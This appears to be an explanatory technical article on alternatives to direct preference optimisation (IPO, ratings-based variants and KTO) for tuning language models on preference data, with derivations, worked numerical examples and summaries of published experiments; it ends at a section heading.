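# Alternatives to direct preference optimisation for tuning generative models on preference data

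## How preference tuning and direct preference optimisation work

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for tuning a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. For each prompt, an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. Training then makes the chosen response more probable relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the same kind of data but needs a second model to score outputs and a reinforcement learning stage to raise the scores. Researchers have since published many alternatives to DPO, many of which alter one or two steps in its derivation, which begins with RLHF.

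### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and tuning changes those probabilities. Researchers call the model being tuned the policy, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. Later tuning starts from the SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, which the policy should stay close to.

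The next step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking is then split into pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. In each pair, the higher-ranked response is the preferred response and the other is the rejected response.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt to ask people for scores instead of comparisons. People struggled to make consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, and in synthetic tests comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Even with comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. According to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, most DPO today uses preferences from a strong language model rather than from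 people.

### Turning choices into scores

RLHF uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Learning such numbers from choices requires an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

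$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo documented the formula in 1928 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Elo ratings in chess use a closely related formula.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators will prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between rewards matter. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant, and DPO relies on this property.

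To fit the reward model, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. This is ordinary maximum likelihood: it picks the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the assumption makes preferences depend only on reward differences and rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Real preferences violate both conditions.

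### High reward without straying far

The reward model is only an estimate, so a policy tuned to maximise it may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. When this happens, the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned a small model to continue passages from books in a positive tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The further they let the policy move from its starting point, the higher the reward rose and the less natural the text became.

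RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In this objective it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the divergence penalty, so a large $\beta$ holds the policy close to the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the annotators judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to preserve coherence and relevance.

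Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta = 1$. A policy identical to the reference model gets an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than no tuning. The policy with the highest total is between these two.

Its exact form follows from a few lines of algebra. Put both terms under one average:

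$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The right-hand side resembles a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it a proper distribution:

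$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability of each response multiplied by exp(reward/$\beta$) and normalised.

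| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum | Log-ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 2.79$, and the optimum scores $\log 2.79 \approx 1.03$ on the objective, against 0.70 for the reference model. B has the middle reward and barely moves. With $\beta = 10$ the optimum would be about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to where it started. With $\beta = 0.1$, C would take more than 99.99%. (The formula also has a Bayesian reading, with the reference model as the prior.)

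The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute over three responses, but for a language model it covers every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it. RLHF instead approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy. Training on the current policy's own outputs is called on-policy training.

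### Forward and reverse KL

The algebra turned a problem about reward into a problem about matching a target distribution, $\pi^*$. KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, so there are two ways to measure the mismatch:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

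Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the target's. *FlowCPO* (2026) points out that parts of the target that the policy rarely visits therefore contribute little to reverse KL. For example, a policy that never produces A, and produces B with probability 0.36 and C with probability 0.64, has a reverse KL of only about 0.20 from the target in the table. Its forward KL is infinite because the target produces A 18% of the time and the policy gives A zero probability.

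RLHF's objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, whereas SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, with the example data as the target. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the broad spread of probability in models that learn by likelihood to this use of forward KL. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. This contrast matters only when the policy cannot match the target exactly, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes.

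Even then, the shorthand can mislead about why tuned models lose variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target, and that when the penalty is weak, the target itself is often concentrated, whichever direction the penalty takes. In the three-response example, for instance, a policy that matches the target perfectly at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always produces C.

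Forward KL also requires an average over the target's responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) notes that a language model has too many possible responses to compute this average directly, so methods that use forward KL have to work around the problem.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

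$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the table, adding $\log Z \approx 1.03$ to the log-ratios −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 returns the rewards 0, 1 and 2. For a real model $Z(x)$ is still out of reach, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward. In the difference it cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotators' choices that contains two language models and no reward model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

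$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of a response, $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$.

The loss for each preference pair is calculated from four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under each of the two models. Lambert's implementation of the loss takes four lines of code. The policy does not generate responses during training.

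A gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the expression inside the sigmoid in the loss. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $u = 0$ and $\sigma(-u) = 0.5$. For a comparison in which C beat A, $\sigma(-u)$ has dropped to 0.12 by the time $u$ reaches 2. Comparisons in which A beat C have the opposite effect, with a factor of 0.88 at that point. If annotators choose C 88% of the time, the two effects cancel at $u = 2$, which is the difference in reward between C and A.

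In DPO, $\beta$ sets how large a gap between log-ratios corresponds to a given strength of preference, rather than multiplying a penalty as it does in RLHF. An 88% preference corresponds to a gap of 2 when $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 20 when $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, but Raheja and Pochhi note that the constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy before it reaches that solution.

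How much this matters depends on the data. Suppose the dataset compares A with C many times but never includes B. The loss fixes the gap between the log-ratios of A and C but doesn't constrain the log-ratio of B. The optimum (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) has the lowest possible loss, but so does a policy that gives A 0.05, B 0.80 and C 0.15. This second policy scores about 0.47 on the original objective, well below the untuned reference model. It also makes C, the response that annotators usually preferred, less likely than before tuning, an effect known as likelihood displacement. In theory, then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

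DPO's first results were good. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO had a win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tuned model's output) of about 61%, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Lambert recalls that DPO arrived in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that it took until the autumn to find data and settings that worked. Developers still use it, for example in Olmo 3 (November 2025), and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combines it with another loss. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

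### What the alternatives change

Five features of DPO have attracted most of the redesign:

- The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so when annotators are unanimous the gap has no finite resting point.
- Every training example needs two responses to the same prompt, while a lot of everyday feedback, such as a thumbs-up, concerns only one.
- Training needs the reference model's probability for every response, which costs memory or an extra pass over the data.
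- The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, and no set of scores can represent preferences that run in a circle.
- The dataset is fixed before training starts (offline training), so annotators never judge what the policy has learned to write since.

Raheja and Pochhi sort the methods in a similar way, by preference model, by how they hold the policy near a reference, and by where the data come from. Across these categories, some alternatives keep DPO's log-ratio but put it into a different loss, while others start from a different target distribution and derive a new way to train towards it. *Beyond RLHF*, for instance, analyses an objective that also rewards entropy, which means spreading probability widely. This flattens the reference distribution before the reward reweights it, so responses the reference model rarely gives have a better chance.

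## IPO, which sets a finite target for each comparison

Suppose annotators compare A with B several times and choose B every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward gives B a 100% chance of winning, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 before training, 0.47 when the gap is 5, and 0.13 when it is 20. At a gap of 20, the policy is about 290 million times as likely to produce B as A, compared with 0.6 times for the reference model. A different $\beta$ changes how fast the loss falls, but the loss has no minimum, so $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

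Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this problem and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to address it. They point out that a small sample of annotators often agrees unanimously even when the wider group is divided. If 80% of annotators would prefer B, three of them will all choose B about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

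RLHF may be less prone to this problem. Developers usually regularise the reward model, so it underfits unanimous labels and gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can still counterbalance. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Stopping training early helps, but then the stopping time, rather than $\beta$, determines how far the policy moves.

### A general objective

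Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. The framework is called ΨPO. $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, as in RLHF.

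Choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, leads to DPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ equal $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(x,y)$ minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective and therefore the same optimum as DPO.

On the log-odds scale, raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts for as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and a 100% chance has infinite log-odds. IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q) = q$, so the first improvement counts for 0.009 and the second for 0.41. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which takes the reference model as $\mu$, describes the result as RLHF with a different reward, namely the average probability of beating a response from the reference model. This reward cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always counterbalances a finite reward. The objective also makes sense when preferences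 are cyclic, because it does not require each response to have a score.

### Deriving the squared loss

The optimal policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the average preference $p(y \succ \mu)$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Let $h_\pi(y,y')$ be the log-ratio of $y$ minus the log-ratio of $y'$. The normalising constant cancels in this difference, as it does in DPO, so at the optimum

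$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\beta}$$

A squared loss could train the policy to satisfy this equation, but the dataset contains individual choices rather than average preferences. Azar and colleagues therefore substitute the label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost, for the difference on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h_\pi(y,y') - \frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

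Substituting the label for the true preference difference works only on average over all pairs. For a single pair, the two can disagree even in expectation. If annotators are evenly split between two equally good responses, the label averages 0.5, while the true difference is 0. To see why the substitution works on average, write $h_\pi(y,y') = a(y) - a(y')$, where $a$ is the log-ratio. Since $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, multiplying $h_\pi$ by either the label or the true difference gives the same average, $\mathbb{E}[a(y)(2p(y \succ \mu) - 1)]$. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimiser.

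Each recorded comparison enters this loss twice. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the target for $h_\pi$ is $1/\beta$. With the order reversed, the label and the target are both 0. Averaging the two squares and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

In the loss, $\beta$ sets the target gap. When $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, and reaching it multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^5 \approx 148$, from 0.6 to about 89. Going past the target raises the loss, and a gap of 10 gives the same loss as no training. When $\beta = 1$, the target is 0.5 and the odds stop just short of even.

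If annotators disagree about A and B, and the data contain no other pairs, the gap settles at $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is the share who prefer B.

| Share preferring B | DPO's final gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's final gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5 |

A value of $\beta$ that suits DPO therefore need not suit IPO. Conventions also differ between papers. Raheja and Pochhi write IPO with a target of $1/\beta$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$, and they use ΨPO to mean a convex function of the log-ratio gap rather than a function of the preference probability.

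### Tests on small bandit problems

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and the policy chooses among a few fixed actions. They worked out the simplest case by hand, with two actions, a uniform reference policy, and a first action that always wins. DPO gives the first action a probability of 1 for any $\beta$. IPO gives it $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$.

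The IPO paper trained policies over three actions for 18,000 steps, repeating each run with ten random seeds. The dataset contained each pair once, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO learned to choose the top action every time at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO kept the policy spread out when $\beta$ was large. IPO sets the same target gap in log-probability for all three pairs, but these targets conflict because the gap between first and third place must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. The best compromise is a gap of $1/(3\beta)$ between neighbours in the ranking. At $\beta = 1$, this gives probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%.

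Another experiment concerned actions that never win a comparison, which must be common when possible responses vastly outnumber labels. The paper reports that DPO drove the probability of such an action to zero at every $\beta$, whereas with IPO, how far it fell depended on $\beta$. However, the printed dataset contains only two comparisons, both between the same two of the three actions, with one win for each. The DPO and IPO losses are both at their minimum on such data before training starts, so the dataset was probably misprinted.

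The last experiment used four actions. The first three formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth action and DPO favoured the first, which the paper attributes to the 99% result. This explanation is incomplete. When every pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their average chance of winning, which is 0.69 for the fourth action and 0.50 for the first (counting a comparison with itself as a tie). DPO's exact optimum would then also favour the fourth action, so the difference must have come from uneven sampling or from the optimisation.

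These experiments confirm the problem with unanimous labels, but they involve no language model, and Azar and colleagues left larger tests to future work. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied a family of convex losses that includes both DPO and IPO. It found that different members achieve similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model, though their best settings differ. Tuning DPO carefully may therefore achieve much of what IPO gains by changing the loss.

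### What a finite gap leaves open

Like DPO, IPO permits likelihood displacement, because its loss does not constrain responses that the data never compare. If the data compare only A and B, B always wins and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gives C 90%, B 9.89% and A 0.11% has the lowest possible loss, even though B's probability has fallen from 30%.

Azar and colleagues' proof that the IPO loss has a single minimum assumes that the compared responses cover everything the reference model can produce. In an appendix, they show that the loss has infinitely many minima without that assumption. Preference datasets for language models typically hold two responses per prompt, which is nowhere near full coverage.

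*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasises that, even with full coverage, IPO's optimum depends on how often annotators saw each response. For A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's final gap between C and B is 1.66 if A supplies 80% of the compared responses and B and C supply 10% each. The gap is 2.23 if C supplies the 80% instead. DPO's gap is 10 in both cases, because the Bradley–Terry model holds here and the difference in reward does not depend on sampling.

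*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the uniform target. The loss sets the same target gap whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better, so it pushes close pairs too hard and holds back clear ones. This objection is somewhat weaker when each pair has many labels, because disagreement among them shrinks the final gap, as the table above shows. When each pair has only one label, the gap can be moderated only by what the model learns from similar pairs.

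Another option is to optimise the objective directly, without the squared loss, as Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) do with debiased IPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. At each step the policy and the reference model generate new responses, and an AI judge estimates how often the policy's responses would beat the reference model's. The method uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias, then subtracts it. The KL penalty is explicit and applies to whatever the policy generates, so it keeps the probability of C from drifting freely. This requires generating and judging responses throughout training. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the method beat simple mixtures of human and AI labels and came close to training on clean labels alone.

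### Adding ratings to the comparisons

Some datasets record how good each response is as well as which one won. UltraFeedback, for example, includes scores from GPT-4. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, use such scores to set a different target for each pair. They add the rating $\hat r$ to the unknown reward in the RLHF objective, with weight $\beta/\beta_1$, so that the optimum becomes

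$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta_1}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives Ratings DPO (RDPO). Replacing the log-sigmoid with IPO's parabola gives Ratings IPO (RIPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RIPO}} = \sum_i \left(\beta h_i - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta \hat r_i - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

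where $h_i$ is the log-ratio gap for pair $i$ and $\Delta \hat r_i$ is the preferred response's rating minus the rejected one's. The target gap is now $1/(2\beta) + \Delta \hat r_i/\beta_1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, a rating difference of 2 raises the target from 5 to 7, and the odds of B over A stop at about 660 instead of 89. Two responses with equal ratings still have a target of 5, so RIPO only partly answers the complaint about close pairs.

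The paper's guarantees cover RDPO and a related method, ML-RDPO, but not RIPO. The known bound on how far DPO falls short of the best policy depends on an error term that grows with $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. Raising $R$ from 1 to 2 multiplies $e^{4R}$ by about 55. RDPO's bound uses the smaller of this error term and the mean squared error of the rating differences. Accurate ratings can therefore improve the bound, and inaccurate ones do not worsen it, provided that $\beta_1$ suits the ratings' accuracy, which developers rarely know.

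ML-RDPO instead keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared penalty for mismatched ratings. Its guarantee assumes that rating errors are normally distributed. The method can also use pairs without ratings, and it outperformed DPO even when half of the training data had no ratings.

In experiments on UltraFeedback with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RIPO did worse on average than RDPO, which had the highest win rate against GPT-4 in three of six tests. With the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, however, RIPO was one of the two best methods and RDPO came third. RIPO and RDPO were comparable at 360 million parameters, and RDPO was clearly ahead at 1.7 billion.

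Viano and colleagues also tested how the trust setting, $\beta_1$, affects RDPO. On Zephyr-7B, $\beta_1 = 0.1$ raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 15.1% to 23.4%, but $\beta_1 = 1$ lowered it to 11.7%. When they swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, results barely changed at $\beta_1 = 0.1$ but worsened quickly at $\beta_1 = 0.025$. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did best at $\beta_1 = 0.005$, a difference that their theory does not explain.

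Viano and colleagues cite an earlier use of ratings in preference tuning by the developers of Nemotron-4 340B, who followed DPO with a rating-based method on 300,000 examples. The developers could filter the preferred responses loosely because a poor response that beat a worse one still had a low rating. RDPO, RIPO and ML-RDPO use only the difference between the two ratings, so scores of 9 and 8 have the same effect as scores of 2 and 1, even though a developer would probably want the policy to imitate both responses in the first pair and neither in the second.

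## KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad

A thumbs-up marks a single response as good without comparing it to another, and it is cheaper to collect than a comparison. To get a comparison from people, a developer has to generate two responses to the same prompt and have someone read both. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes this as extremely expensive and hard to scale. Chat products usually show one response, and some users rate it by clicking a button beneath it. DPO and IPO need comparisons, so they cannot use these ratings.

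In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on single responses labelled good or bad. Their earlier experiment had suggested that such labels might be enough. They ran a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on all but the largest of seven models, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

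### A value function from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses. People compare each outcome $z$ with a reference point $z_0$, such as their current wealth. From experiments with monetary gambles, Kahneman and Tversky estimated the value that a typical person places on an outcome:

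$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0 - z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

A gain of \$100 has a value of 58 and a loss of \$100 has a value of −129, so losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A gain of \$200 has a value of 106, less than twice that of a \$100 gain, because sensitivity decreases further from the reference point.

KTO puts the log-ratio, $a(x,y)$, in the place of money. It also replaces the power function, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function:

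$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(a(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - a(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good (desirable) response and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. Training lowers the loss by raising the log-ratios of good responses and lowering those of bad ones. In KTO, $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off as the log-ratio moves away from the reference point.

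The separate weights allow for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. This advice favours gains over losses, the reverse of what Kahneman and Tversky found in people, so the link with prospect theory is fairly loose. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that more weight on bad examples may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

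### Estimating the reference point

DPO compares the preferred response with the rejected one. KTO has no second response, so it uses the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the policy's average log-ratio, as its point of comparison. Measuring this properly would require generating new responses throughout training, which is slow.

KTO estimates the KL divergence by pairing each prompt in a microbatch (the examples processed together) with the next example's response. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero, since a KL divergence is never negative. It doesn't use the matched pairs because many of their responses were chosen for being especially good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. The estimate is biased, but it requires only one extra pass through the model.

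Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point, $z_0$, discourages crude solutions. If the policy raises the probability of good responses in a way that also moves it far from the reference model, $z_0$ rises too and the value barely improves. However, training treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the reference point can change the size of an update but not its direction.

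### One training step

Suppose a microbatch contains three prompts with one response each, $\beta = 0.1$, and both weights are 1. The first and third responses are good and the second is bad. Partway through training, their log-ratios are 4, 1 and −30. The mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 3, −1 and 4, which average 2, so $z_0 = 2$.

Each example then changes the log-probability of its response with weight $\lambda_y \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)$, where $z = a(x,y) - z_0$.

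| Response | Label | Log-ratio | Minus reference point | Value | Loss | Weight and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0248, up |
| 2 | bad | 1 | −1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0249, down |
| 3 | good | −30 | −32 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.0038, up |

The third response has by far the highest loss but the smallest weight. In DPO, a pair misranked by the same margin would have a weight of 0.096, close to the maximum of 0.1. KTO's weight is greatest at the reference point, where it equals $\beta/4$, and decreases on either side of it.

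### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested KTO on four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined three public sets of comparisons: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. For KTO, they labelled each preferred response good and each rejected response bad, discarding the record of which responses were paired. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with responses from the SFT data.

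After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, it beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. DPO without SFT produced much longer responses and tended to invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant. On the two larger Llama models, KTO did about as well without SFT as with it.

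In another experiment, they trained an SFT version of Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback for one pass through the data.

| Method | GSM8K (maths) | BBH (reasoning) | TydiQA (multilingual questions) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
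| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |

KTO's largest gain over DPO was 13.5 points in maths, though it lost about 5 points on multilingual questions. It kept most of its gains when trained on only one response per prompt, which halved the data and left no pairs.

To test KTO with few positive examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good responses from Llama-7B's training data. When this left one good response for every ten bad ones, they set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset. On OpenAssistant, with GPT-4 as the judge, Mistral-7B had a win rate of 60.0% with DPO, 65.2% with KTO, and 63.1% with KTO on one response per prompt, which used 72% less data. The margins of error were nearly ±4 points, so these results do not clearly show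 which method is better. Human judges saw a larger difference, preferring KTO's output to the SFT response 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, over 214 comparisons for each.

These experiments used DPO's usual learning rate for both methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues later found that KTO works best with a rate 2 to 10 times higher, so the experiments may have understated KTO's performance. On the other hand, all the labels came from datasets of comparisons. The experiments did not test KTO on feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, where users choose when to respond and may apply different standards.

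### Ignoring noise, and ignoring hard examples

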